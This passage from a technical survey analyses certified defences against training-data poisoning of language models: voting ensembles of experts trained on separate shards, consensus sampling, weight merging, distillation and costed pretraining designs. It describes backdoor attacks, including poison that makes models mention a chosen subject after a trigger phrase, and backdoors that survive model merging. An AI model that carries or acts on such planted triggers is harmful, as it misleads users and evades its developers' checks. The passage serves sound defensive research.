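The tests used batches of 100 prompts, not conversations. An attacker who cares about one prompt in a batch has no reason to attack the other 99. In a conversation, the experts read earlier answers before voting on later ones, so a changed first answer could change the votes on the second. To certify a conversation, the operator would have to include the harmful first answer in the text when calculating the votes on the second, as TPA does within a single sentence.

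### Sampling without breaking the proof

Language models often choose tokens partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the token to which it assigns the highest probability, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. As with randomness in training, this randomness does not break the certificate as long as the random numbers do not depend on the training data.

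The random number for each vote could come from hashing a secret key, the prompt, the expert's number and the token's position. An expert whose shard is unchanged would then vote for the same token when given the same text. The certificate would apply only to the text produced with that key, because a different key might produce a different text, which would need its own certificate.

Using a single stream of random numbers for all the experts would be risky, because if a poisoned expert used one number more or fewer than before, all the later experts would receive different numbers and might change their votes. The computation of each expert's probabilities also has to be repeatable, because tiny rounding differences can decide a close choice.

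However, giving every expert the same random number at a given position is safe and should increase agreement. Suppose two experts both give one token a 60% probability and another 40%. They agree 52% of the time if they use separate random numbers, but always agree if they use the same number and a fixed order for the tokens. Ghitu and Wicker used temperatures of 0.25 and 0.15 for their certificates but do not explain how they handled the random numbers.

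### Five hundred experts choosing a tool

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained models to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples, covering 150 tools, into 500 shards of 100 examples and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, on each shard. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For the validity certificates, they treated every other valid tool call as harmful.

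The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the training examples, which is about the largest radius that 500 experts can provide. The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. The experiment did not include a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost by dividing the data.

A radius of 249 also requires all or almost all of the 500 experts to vote for the same call, so they must have agreed this closely in about half of the tests. Ghitu and Wicker report accuracy and radius separately, so their results don't show how many of the near-unanimous answers were right. A third of all answers were wrong, and some of these may well have been certified with a large radius.

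### Certifying chat answers

The second set of experiments used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers into 20 shards and trained experts from three small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the average number of tokens certified from the start of an answer. The harmful texts in the last two columns are the helpful but unsafe answers from the data.

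| Model | Stable against 1 change | Same, with run-off | Stable against 9 changes | Same, with run-off | Valid against 1 change | Valid against 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6.14 | 8.09 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 20.78 | 9.21 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.75 | 8.31 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 20.49 | 8.19 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 6.30 | 7.96 | 0.45 | 1.30 | 25.43 | 8.56 |

With a plain vote, about six tokens, only part of a sentence, were stable against a single change. Against nine changes, the average was half a token or less. Validity lasted much longer, as one would expect, because most changes to an answer do not produce the specified harmful one.

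Run-off election, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2023, holds a second round between the two most popular tokens, in which each expert votes for the one it assigns a higher probability. If the two experts that voted for C in the 12–6–2 example rank A above B, A wins the second round by 14 to 6 and can withstand three changes instead of two. The certificate also has to rule out attacks that put a different rival in the second round and make it win. Here, three changes can't do that if the six experts that voted for B rank A above C.

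Ghitu and Wicker report that, with the run-off, the first token was stable against one change on every test prompt for all three models. That would mean the second round was never close, even though up to 14% of first-round votes were too close to certify. They do not explain how they calculated these certificates, so the run-off figures deserve some caution.

The way they collected the votes may also help explain the short stable lengths. According to their appendix, they had each expert answer a prompt only once and stored the answers for comparison. If they then counted votes at each position, two experts whose wording differed early on would disagree at most later positions even if they were saying the same thing. The certificates would still be correct, but the experts should agree for longer if they vote on a shared text, as described above.

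The certificate for batches of prompts gave its largest gains on validity. Against nine changes, it raised the average harmless length to at least 21 tokens for every model. This is an average over the 100 prompts in a batch, so it guarantees less about any particular prompt.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that fine-tuning on examples is much more secure than preference training. Their results do not isolate the effect of the training method, because the tool experiment used 25 times as many shards and had a much narrower range of possible answers. Under either method, experts would probably agree more when choosing among 150 tools than when writing a chat reply.

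### Protection that the certificate does not explain

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the preference-trained ensembles. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured how much more often these models mentioned the subject than a model trained on clean data did.

In the most successful attack, on OLMo-1B, the increase was 48.9 percentage points for a single model but only 5.7 points for the ensemble. The ensemble did better than the single model in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two temperatures.

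The certificate cannot explain this, because with 20 shards it covers at most nine or ten changes. The poisoned examples came from across the whole data set, so each shard would have contained roughly the same proportion of poison as the full set.

Much of the protection may have come from the experts' short training. Each expert trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, which kept the total the same but gave each expert far less exposure to the poison. The learning rate also warmed up over the first 100 steps, which was 40% of each expert's training but only 2% of the single model's. The researchers would have needed to test the experts individually to separate the effects.

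Voting may have helped too. If poisoned experts mention Tesla at different points in an answer, the word may never win a vote. That protection would be weaker against an attacker who taught all the experts to begin their answers with the same sentence.

### How much agreement comes from the shared model

All of these experiments begin with one pretrained model and assume it is clean, so the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data.

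The shared model also makes the radii hard to interpret. If Ghitu and Wicker had used 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct without further training, the copies would have agreed on every tool call at temperature zero. The radius would have been 249 everywhere, with an accuracy of 40%.

The fine-tuned experts learned something in common, because accuracy rose by 27 points. In another version of the experiment, Ghitu and Wicker froze the first 13 layers and trained only the last three. The experts then shared more of their weights, but the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%. This suggests that agreement didn't come mainly from the shared weights, and that learning the task well also helped the experts agree.

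But an expert cannot have learned all 150 tools from 100 examples. If the examples were spread evenly across tools, about half of the experts would have trained on no examples of a given tool. Their near-unanimous votes must therefore have depended heavily on the original model's existing ability to read requests and choose tools.

A simple test would compare the radii on prompts where fine-tuning changed the original model's answer with the radii on prompts where it did not. Large radii on the changed answers would show that models can reliably learn the same thing from separate shards. The published figures do not include this comparison.

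*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of combining models that separates what they learned in fine-tuning from the agreement they inherited from their base model. The method fine-tunes one copy of the base model on each source of data, then compares every copy's next-token probabilities with those of the base. If all the copies raise a token's probability, or all lower it, the combined model uses the smallest of their changes. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability. The resulting values are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

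Suppose the base model gives a token 30%, and three copies give it 31%, 32% and 35%. The combined value is 31% before rescaling. If one copy had left it at 30%, the combined value would have stayed at 30%, however much the others had raised it. In both cases, all three copies could choose the token in a plurality vote, even though fine-tuning had barely changed its probability.

In tests by Narang and colleagues, models trained on the combined output kept skills that the sources shared and showed less of the unwanted behaviour taught by individual sources. In one test, the model could still classify users' requests and gave unsafe medical advice less often. The method does not provide a poisoning certificate, and one malicious source can cancel a useful change by failing to move in the same direction as the others. The rule may also preserve a backdoor in the base model.

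They also object that certificates that count poisoned examples are unsuitable when a malicious source can corrupt everything it supplies. But a certificate can count sources instead, as those in federated learning do.

These experiments therefore give little indication of how large the radii would be for experts pretrained from random weights. Such experts would have no shared model to make their wording and habits alike, so any agreement would have to come from similar data and training.

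### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to combine k models without majority votes or a list of harmful texts. The method assumes that at least s of the models are safe, meaning very unlikely to produce harmful text, but doesn't require knowing which ones.

The method picks a model at random and has it write a complete answer, y. It then asks all k models how probable they consider that answer. It accepts y with probability

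(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

and otherwise tries again with another randomly chosen model. If it has not accepted an answer after R attempts, it abstains. Only the s smallest probabilities count in the top line, so an unsafe model cannot get its answer accepted just by being very confident in it.

The bound on harmful output follows from this rule. On each attempt, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting y cancels the denominator and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. This average can't exceed the average over any group of s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful answers shows that the chance of returning one on a single attempt is at most the average risk of the s safest models. With up to R attempts, the chance is at most R times that.

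Suppose that two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, and the third always gives one. With s = 2 and ten attempts, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000.

This would give another kind of poisoning guarantee if the experts were trained on separate shards. If k is 20 and s is 11, nine poisoned documents can affect at most nine experts, leaving at least 11 clean ones. The risk would then be at most R times the average risk of those clean experts. The bound applies to every prompt and every set of harmful answers at once, so nobody has to list the answers in advance. But it only limits the probability of harm, and it is useful only if the clean experts are safe. The chance of getting a harmful answer also grows each time an attacker repeats the question.

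The method abstains if it rejects the answer on every attempt. If Z is the chance of accepting an answer on one attempt, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is (1 − Z)^R. Z depends on how much the models' probabilities overlap. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, Z is at least 0.1. Ten attempts would then leave up to a 35% chance of abstaining. It would take 44 attempts to reduce this below 1%, but the limit on harmful output would then be 44 times the safe models' average risk.

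Two good models may write equally sensible long answers in different words, and each may give the other's exact text a tiny probability. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can therefore shrink exponentially with length, and they consider the method better suited to short, tightly specified outputs. Their guarantee of a low abstention rate also requires a majority of the models to be safe. With fewer safe models, the bound on harm still holds, but an attacker may be able to make the system abstain every time.

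A test of the method used an image generator in which one of three sources had a credit card number hidden in its pictures. In 30 trials, the method never returned a picture containing a card number. It abstained in 37% of trials when allowed one attempt and in none when allowed four.

This test was deliberately easy because the other two sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The unsafe source also gave its own pictures a probability of one and all others zero. Here the formula predicts abstention rates of 50% with one attempt and about 6% with four, consistent with Kalai and colleagues' results. The rates for separately trained language models could be much higher.

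Experts that start from a common seed model would probably overlap more, and so abstain less, than experts trained from random weights. However, the bound does not protect against a backdoor that they all inherit from the seed model.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It stores the answers it rejects. If all R attempts fail, it selects up to s of the stored answers with the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to that answer, then returns the answer with the largest sum.

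This adds a term to the bound. The chance of harmful output is now at most

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that the answer chosen after R failures is harmful. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows, but that happens quickly only if the models overlap substantially. If Z is 0.001 and R is 10, the system has to fall back on a stored answer 99% of the time, and the bound depends almost entirely on ρ.

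The fallback also lets an expert's confidence affect the result again. Suppose one of 20 experts writes the same harmful answer with a probability of one, while any ordinary long answer has a tiny probability under every expert. With ten attempts and s = 11, the method keeps all the rejected answers, and the harmful one wins if it was drawn at least once. The chance of that is about 40%, compared with 5% if the operator picked one expert at random. This calculation assumes almost no overlap between the experts' answers, which is when the fallback would be needed most.

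The paper's experiments show a large improvement, partly because of how abstentions are counted. When unsafe models were in the minority, the original method returned an answer from a safe model 20.4% of the time and abstained 71.8% of the time. The new method returned an answer from a safe model 82.9% of the time, but it also returned answers from unsafe models more often, 17.1% of the time compared with 7.8%. Among the answers returned, 83% came from safe models with the new method, compared with 72% with the original. The tests simulated unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones.

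If an operator has a trusted seed model, a safer alternative would be to let the seed answer by itself after R failed attempts. The extra term would then be (1 − Z)^R times the seed's own risk. No poisoned expert could influence the fallback answer, but the answer would lack whatever the experts had learned from their shards.

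## Running many models or merging them into one

An ordinary language model makes one pass through its network for each token, but a vote among 501 experts takes 501 passes. An operator may therefore want to combine the experts into a single network after training. The combined network would need only one pass per token, but most ways of combining them invalidate the certificate.

### What 500 votes cost

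Ghitu and Wicker measured running times in their tool-choosing experiment. On one graphics processor (GPU), the original model answered a request in 0.3 seconds, while the 500 fine-tuned copies, run one after another, took 150 seconds. Running the copies in parallel on 500 GPUs would cut the latency (how long the user waits) to about 0.3 seconds, but each request would still use 150 seconds of GPU time, which makes up most of the bill.

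Training the copies took little compute compared with running them. Ghitu and Wicker say that training and deploying all 500 took less than two hours on a single GPU. At 150 seconds per request, answering 48 requests would take two hours. Pretraining takes far more compute than this kind of fine-tuning, but a widely used assistant also handles far more requests.

One version reduced computation by letting the copies differ only in the last three of their 16 layers. When all the copies read the same text, the 13 frozen layers produce the same result, so they need to run only once. This version was about six times faster, roughly as expected from the number of layers, but it had the lower accuracy (54%) and the smaller median radius (163). The speedup depends on voting token by token. If each copy wrote a five-token phrase by itself, the texts would soon differ, and the frozen layers would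 have to process each one separately.

Experts pretrained from random weights share no layers, so this saving does not apply. They also need much more memory, because each has its own base weights, while the 500 copies could share one set.

### Waiting for the slowest expert

In token-by-token voting, no expert can start on the next token until the operator has counted enough votes to know the current one. If the operator waits for every vote, each token takes as long as the slowest expert needs to vote. Ghitu and Wicker consider the hardware needed to run 500 experts in parallel infeasible for real-time responses.

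The proof allows some shortcuts, though nobody appears to have tested them with certified voting. For example, the operator can stop early and count all the missing votes for the strongest rival. Suppose there are 501 experts and the operator wants a radius of 10, which requires a lead of 21 votes. If the first 261 experts all agree, the other 240 cannot reduce the lead below 21, so the operator can skip them and save nearly half the computation.

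Developers already speed up ordinary models by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. An ensemble could do the same, with each expert processing the prompt and the draft and voting at every position. The operator would keep the draft up to the first token that lost the vote, replace that token with the winner and start a new draft from there. The final text would be identical to the output of token-by-token voting, so the certificate would hold even if the drafting model were poisoned. The experts would need to synchronize less often, but every expert would still process every token.

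Certifying that a harmful sentence cannot appear takes additional computation. Ghitu and Wicker prompt every expert again at each token of the sentence, so the number of model calls is the number of experts times the number of tokens. Voting on five-token phrases cuts this to a fifth. The harmful sentence is known in advance, and a standard language model can predict the next token at every position in a single pass, so an operator could probably save more computation by running each expert on the whole sentence once.

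It may also be enough to vote only on the decisions that matter most. An assistant could use a single model for its chat replies and have the experts vote only on which tool to use, showing them just the user's request. The certificate would cover the choice of tool but not the rest of the conversation.

### Running only the best-suited experts

BTM and C-BTM reduce computation by running only a few experts at a time. C-BTM measures how close the text so far is to the centre of each cluster, then runs the experts for the nearest clusters. Gururangan and colleagues found that two or four experts predicted text about as well as all of them, and that one expert did better than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same amount of computation. With 128 clusters, four experts contain only 3.1% of the parameters.

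On the six classification tasks, the 16-expert model scored 69.9% with all 16 experts active, 68.8% with four and 65.4% with one. GPU time grows with the number of active experts, but latency stays the same as for one expert if they run in parallel.

Li and colleagues likewise lost almost nothing by using only the best 8 of their 64 experts. A few experts had most of the weight. For IMDB film reviews, the expert trained on film and television reviews had 66% of the weight, and the next, trained on book reviews, had 11%.

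Running fewer experts saves computation but leaves fewer votes, which lowers the largest possible radius. If ties go against the winner, eight experts can tolerate at most three changed votes, four can tolerate one, and two can't tolerate any. When a 128-cluster model runs only four experts, the other 124 add nothing to the radius. An attacker who wants to change answers about medicine needs to corrupt only two of the four experts closest to the subject.

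If a hash assigns the documents, the operator therefore has little reason to train more experts than they can run. An operator who can run only 21 would get the same maximum radius from 21 large shards as from 501 small ones, and the experts trained on the large shards would be better trained.

Specialised experts allow a compromise. The operator could sort the corpus into 32 subjects using a trusted classifier, then hash the documents on each subject into 21 shards. Of the resulting 672 experts, only the 21 for the relevant subject would have to run, and they could reach a radius of 10. However, each expert would see only about 1/672 of the corpus.

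How the operator selects experts matters less when the experts vote than when their probabilities are averaged. C-BTM's choice does not depend on the experts' outputs, so poisoning an expert cannot cause it to be selected if the cluster centres come from trusted data. Under BTM's rule, poisoning can still cause an expert to be selected when a trigger is present, but that expert would have only one vote among the eight highest-ranked experts. A document that affects one expert can change at most one of the eight votes, so the usual radius formula still holds.

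### Averaging the experts' weights

Averaging the experts' weights produces a single network the size of one expert. Li and colleagues compared an equal average with one whose proportions they set for each domain, based on how well each expert predicted sample text from that domain. The table shows perplexity (lower is better), averaged over the eight training domains, for experts of four sizes.

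| Model | 125 million | 350 million | 750 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 19.9 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Equal average of the experts | 47.4 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Best single expert for the domain | 18.0 | 15.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Average fitted to the domain | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Ensemble | 17.2 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 |

The equal average was worse than an ordinary model at every size. The fitted average came close to the ensemble, but each domain requires a different one, so the operator has to know what kind of text to expect. Gururangan and colleagues consider averaging a poor fit for C-BTM, which reweights the experts for every new context.

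Averaging also works only if the experts start from the same trained seed model. When Li and colleagues skipped the seed phase, the averaged network's perplexity was in the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random weights. The best results came from spending about 60–70% of the updates on the seed. An operator therefore cannot average experts that share no training, which are the easiest to certify.

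In a test by Shi and colleagues, an equal average of a public model and three expert models scored 39.6 across 24 tasks. The public model alone scored 36.9, and FlexOlmo scored 47.8. On mathematics, the equal average scored 17.5, while the mathematics expert alone scored 50.4.

Even when averaging works well, the certificate is lost. If w₁ to w_k are the weights of k experts, the merged network has the weights

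w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k) / k

An attacker can shift w by any amount Δ by shifting just one expert by kΔ. The certificate assumes that one poisoned document could give the attacker complete control of an expert. Under that assumption, one document could give the merged network any weights, so the radius is zero. Real training would probably not move the weights nearly that far, but nobody has proved a useful limit on how far one document can move them.

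An operator could limit a poisoned expert's influence, for example by taking the median of each weight instead of the mean. If five experts have values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for a weight, the median is 0.3. An attacker who controls the first expert can raise the median to 0.4 but no higher. This would stop crude sabotage, but the merged network would still change, and small shifts in billions of weights could add up to a large change in behaviour. Voting avoids this problem because it chooses between separate tokens, so poisoning leaves the winning token unchanged if its lead is large enough.

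### Joining modules

FlexOlmo joins the experts' feedforward blocks instead of averaging them, but the certificate doesn't hold for it either. A poisoned expert in one of its 32 layers changes the input to the layers above, so even clean experts may produce different outputs.

This design saves a moderate amount of computation by using only 20 of its 37 billion parameters for each token. These figures imply that one expert and the public model together would have about 11 billion parameters. A vote among the seven such pairs that the data owners originally trained would therefore use nearly 80 billion per token, about four times as many as the merged network, and would certify a radius of at most three.

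### Does merging dilute a backdoor?

Merging might still weaken backdoors in practice. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) trained copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They planted a different backdoor in each of five copies by poisoning 20% of the training examples. The backdoors worked 95% of the time on average, but this fell to 23.1% after they averaged the five copies with a clean one. The clean model gave the attacker's answer 18.4% of the time by mistake, so merging had removed most of the effect. The method also worked on Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, and the average reduction across their experiments was about 75%.

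These conditions were favourable, because each backdoor was present in only one of the six models. When the researchers merged a backdoored model with just one clean model, the backdoors still worked 35% to 66% of the time. One backdoor worked 99.5% of the time after its model was merged with a clean model trained on a different set of reviews, and it took three such models to bring the rate down to 13.1%. The success rate also depended on how long each model had trained. It was 67.3% after merging when the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and the clean one for three.

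Arora and colleagues explain the effect by saying that the backdoor becomes a minority in the merged model. *BadJudge* (2025), which uses merging to protect language models that grade other models' answers, similarly links the dilution to the compromised model's small weight. But an attacker who scatters the same poison across the web could plant one backdoor in most of the experts, so that it would no longer be in the minority.

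An attacker may also prepare for the merger. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) considers malicious developers who upload a backdoored language model for others to merge with clean ones, and warns that the merged model may inherit the backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors that stay dormant until the merger. Fine-tuning the malicious model before the merger exposed the backdoor but did not remove it, and the merged model still inherited it. Fine-tuning after the merger worked better, reducing the attack's success rate to below 25%.

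Two other clean-up methods helped after some kinds of merging, but the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time after TIES merging. TIES drops small weight changes. When experts change a weight in opposite directions, the standard version chooses the direction with the larger total change rather than taking a majority vote, so one expert with a large enough change can determine the result. Arora and colleagues found TIES hardly better than plain averaging against ordinary backdoors, which succeeded 22.8% of the time after TIES and 23.1% after averaging.

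The attackers in these merging studies supply a whole model, which gives them much more control than someone who can only post poisoned web pages. Dilution may therefore work better against web poisoning than these attacks suggest. In a system like FlexOlmo, however, data owners supply trained weights, so a malicious owner could try a similar attack.

Merging also cannot be expected to remove a weakness inherited from the seed, and a seed may have one even if nobody poisoned it. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) notes that pretrained models can have "inherent triggers", natural weaknesses that act like backdoors.

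### Training one student on certified answers

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of others, could in principle keep the certificate with only one model to run. The argument below follows from the vote certificate, but nobody appears to have published it for language models or tested it.

The operator first fixes a list of prompts from a trusted source. The experts vote on an answer to each prompt, and the student trains on the winning answers. The student must start from trusted or random weights, and its training must be repeatable.

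Suppose every answer has a radius of at least r. If an attacker made up to r changes to the experts' data, all the winning answers would stay the same, so the student would have the same training data and end up with exactly the same weights. Its output would therefore be the same for every input, including prompts with triggers the operator has never seen. In this respect, the guarantee is stronger than the ensemble's, which the operator has to calculate separately for each input and which may be zero for some.

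Only the ensemble's winning answers are safe to use for training a student model. Developers often train students on a model's full probabilities because they carry more information, but changing even one expert can alter the ensemble's average probabilities. The prompts also have to be independent of the untrusted corpus. Otherwise, an attacker could change the student by writing some of them.

Voting takes a lot of computation, but each prompt needs only one vote. At 150 seconds of GPU time per answer, 100,000 answers would take about 4,200 GPU-hours. After that, the operator would need to run only the student model.

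### One close vote

The student's radius is the smallest radius of any answer it trains on. If 99,999 answers have a radius of 50 and one has a radius of zero, a single poisoned document could change that answer and so change the student's training data. The certificate must cover the possibility that this one changed example alters the student's behaviour completely. One altered example in 100,000 would probably do little harm, but a certificate of this kind is supposed to hold without assumptions about how training works.

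Close votes are common in open-ended text. In the chat experiments by Ghitu and Wicker, a plain vote by 20 OLMo-1B experts certified the first token against one change on 94.6% of prompts. If prompts were independent, the chance of certifying all 100 in a set of 100 would be about 0.4%, even counting only the first token of each answer.

If the operator discards answers with small radii, the attacker can influence which answers the operator discards. Suppose the operator wants a radius of 10 and keeps only answers with a lead of at least 21. One poisoned document can reduce a lead of 21 to 19, so the student never sees that answer. Another can raise a lead of 19 to 21, so the operator keeps an answer it would otherwise have discarded. With ten documents, an attacker could in the worst case add or remove any answer whose lead is between 1 and 40.

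This gives the attacker less power than changing the answers would. Any answer that has a lead of 21 after ten changes must have been winning before them, so the attacker can't insert an answer that the original ensemble would not have given. But choosing what the student sees may still do harm. For example, removing the refusals on a dangerous subject could leave the student with no examples of refusing.

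The operator can avoid this by selecting prompts without looking at the votes. A trusted seed model could pick the prompts that seem easy, and the attacker couldn't change its choices by tampering with the experts' data. But all the selected prompts would still have to pass.

If only a few answers fail, the operator could train several students. Suppose a fixed rule divides the prompts among 21 students, and five answers have a radius below 10. Those five answers can affect at most five students. The other 16 would be the same after any ten changes, so if the students vote on a new input, a lead of 11 would certify the result against ten changes. This would reduce the number of models running from 501 to 21. But if 5% of the answers had small radii, as in the chat experiment, almost every student with more than a hundred prompts would have at least one, and the method would fail.

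Distillation is therefore most promising for narrow tasks with short answers, such as choosing a tool. Even there, the student's certificate depends on the smallest radius, which is hard to infer from the median of 249. Distillation for general language modelling would need votes on billions of tokens, and some would almost certainly be close.

### Adding noise to the votes

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method for protecting the privacy of training data, also trains a student on votes by models trained on separate shards, but it adds random noise to the vote counts before picking each winner. A close vote can still have either result, but changing one document only slightly changes the probability of each.

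In the simplest version, the operator adds separate noise from a Laplace distribution with scale b to every count. A document that changes one expert's vote takes one vote from one answer and gives it to another. This can multiply the probability of any winner by at most e^(2/b). Over n answers and r changed documents, the probability of ending up with any particular student can grow by a factor of at most

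e^(2nr/b)

The bound holds even if many votes are close. Some versions of PATE discard an answer when a noisy count of the votes for the leading choice is too low. Their privacy calculation accounts for this decision, so discarding weak answers does not create the gap that it creates in the exact certificate.

The noise makes the training data less accurate. For 100 answers, keeping the factor at e (about 2.7) for one document requires b = 200. Even if all 501 experts agreed on a question with two possible answers, noise of this size would make the wrong answer win about 9% of the time. More refined calculations allow less noise when most votes are lopsided. But the limit still grows exponentially with the number of poisoned documents, as it does with a differentially private seed. An exact certificate with a radius of ten would instead guarantee that ten poisoned documents had no effect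 on the student.

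## Three designs costed at pretraining scale

Suppose an operator has a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and wants a certified language model. Nobody has built any of the three designs below, and all their figures are calculated from the voting theorem, a scaling law or experiments on smaller systems. The calculations assume a trusted tokenizer, fixed filters and repeatable training, with ties going against the winner. Unless otherwise stated, each expert has 8 billion parameters, as does the single model used for comparison.

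All three designs take about the same amount of compute to train. Each token trains one model once, so the total matches the compute needed to train the single model on the whole corpus. That is about 7.2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token.

### Design A: 501 experts from scratch

In Design A, the operator hashes the corpus into 501 shards, the minimum for tolerating 250 poisoned documents, and trains one expert from random weights on each shard. Each expert gets about 30 billion tokens. The experts don't share a seed model, so the certificate covers the whole corpus.

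If the operator hashes the text of each document, the radius can reach 250 documents, but one large website could have pages in every shard. If the operator hashes the website's name instead, the radius can reach 250 websites, and therefore also 250 documents, since 250 documents come from at most 250 websites. This guarantee is stronger, but the shards will be less even, and only one expert will learn from each large platform.

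A radius of 250 is a tiny share of such a corpus. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the corpus would contain 15 billion of them, and 250 would be fewer than two in a hundred million. Ghitu and Wicker's tool-choosing ensemble had almost the same median radius, but that was 0.5% of its training examples.

Running the experts takes the most computation. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a single model would have to process 45 trillion tokens before its use took as much computation as its training. Design A makes 501 passes per token, so it would reach that point after 90 billion tokens.

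Smaller experts would reduce the computation needed. Souly and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. At that ratio, experts for shards of this size would have 1.5 billion parameters. Training them would take 19% as much computation as training experts with 8 billion parameters, and each token would take 94 times the computation of the single model instead of 501 times. The refitted scaling law predicts that their perplexity would be about 15% higher than that of the larger experts.

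Wang and Feizi suggest also dividing the width of each layer by the square root of the number of experts. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so the whole ensemble should need about as much computation to run as one full-sized model. In their test with 16 image classifiers, total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying the test images still took 5.7 times as long as with one model. The final layer, which scores the 1,000 possible classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width. A language model's final layer may have to score 256,000 tokens, so the saving would probably be smaller. The rule would also leave each of the 501 experts with only about 16 million parameters.

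Design A depends on the experts favouring the same correct answers. A radius of 50 requires the correct answer to lead by 101 votes, or about 20 percentage points. If the correct answer seldom led by 20 points in a trial with a few experts, the operator would have good reason not to train the rest.

### Design B: 501 copies of a trusted seed

In Design B, the operator trains a seed model on text that the attacker could not have altered, copies it 501 times and trains each copy on one hashed shard of the remaining text. With 100 billion trusted tokens, the certificate covers the other 99.3% of the corpus, and the radius can again reach 250. But a single poisoned document in the seed model's data could affect every copy.

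The 99.3% is also misleading. Each expert gets 100 billion tokens of training from the seed and only 30 billion from its own shard, so the certificate covers 23% of each expert's training text. With a trillion-token seed, it would cover less than 3%.

Under the scaling law, such small shards might add little. If trusted text is as useful as the rest, the 100-billion-token seed alone would have a perplexity 18% higher than the single model's, compared with the 16% calculated earlier for the experts. With a trillion trusted tokens, the seed and the experts would both have a perplexity about 5% higher than the single model's.

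The seed alone is therefore a serious alternative to the ensemble. It was not trained on the untrusted text, so no amount of poison there can change its answers, and it needs one pass per token instead of 501. Design B is worthwhile only if the experts learn something important that the trusted text lacks, such as recent events or new programming libraries. An average over all text could easily hide such a benefit.

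Larger shards would make the design more balanced. With 21 copies, each expert would train on 710 billion tokens after the seed, and the predicted gap would fall to 6%. The radius would be at most 10, and each token would require 21 passes.

A good seed may also reduce the number of examples an expert needs. Wang and colleagues prove their Lethal Dose Conjecture for a task in which inputs are already sorted into the right groups and the learner only has to match each group to its label, which they compare to having a perfect pretrained model. With 150 groups, the learner still needs on the order of 150 examples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by changing roughly one example in 150. Even with a perfect seed, then, the later training can tolerate only a limited amount of poison.

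To trust a hundred billion tokens of text, an operator would have to rely on knowing where it came from and who had kept it since. That is roughly 75 billion words, which 2,500 people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need a year to finish, and they might not recognise poison when they saw it.

A publisher could confirm that its files match the books it printed, but could hardly vouch for every author's intentions. People writing before language models existed had no reason to poison one, which gives older text an advantage. The operator would still need a library or archive to vouch for the dates, and would need to trust the software that scanned the pages. Wang and Feizi mention a related defence, Temporal Aggregation, which trains models on data from different periods and certifies them against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough. An early cutoff makes the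 seed safer but leaves it with less information about the present.

### Design C: nine experts for each subject

Design C is a smaller version of the earlier arrangement of 672 experts. A trusted classifier sorts the documents into 32 domains, and the operator hashes each domain's documents into nine shards instead of 21. This gives 288 experts, each trained on about 52 billion tokens if the domains are equally large. The same classifier assigns each prompt to a domain, and that domain's nine experts vote. Each generated token takes nine forward passes, and the radius is at most 4.

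An expert trained only on medical text may be poor at the arithmetic in a question about doses. To give the experts some general knowledge without a trusted seed, the operator could set aside general text, hash it into nine parts and train a seed on each. The operator would then copy each seed into all 32 domains, so each group of nine voters would contain one descendant of each seed. A poisoned general document could affect 32 experts, but only one of the nine that vote on any token.

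If the classifier sends a medical question to the cookery experts, the certificate remains valid. Nine cookery experts may agree on a wrong answer, and that answer can have a radius of 4. Poison in the corpus can't cause this misrouting, because the classifier doesn't depend on the corpus. A user could still cause it by wording the prompt to resemble another subject, but a poisoning certificate doesn't cover changes to the prompt.

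For a question about drug patents, the operator might consult both the medical and the legal experts. The 18 votes could tolerate eight changed documents, since each document belongs to one domain and so affects only one voter. But a website with both medical and legal pages could affect two voters, so the radius in websites would still be at most four.

With separate domains, an attacker could poison a million sports pages without affecting a medical answer, as long as the classifier labeled none of them medical. But an attacker can write the poison to look medical, and then five documents in five different shards are enough to exceed the radius.

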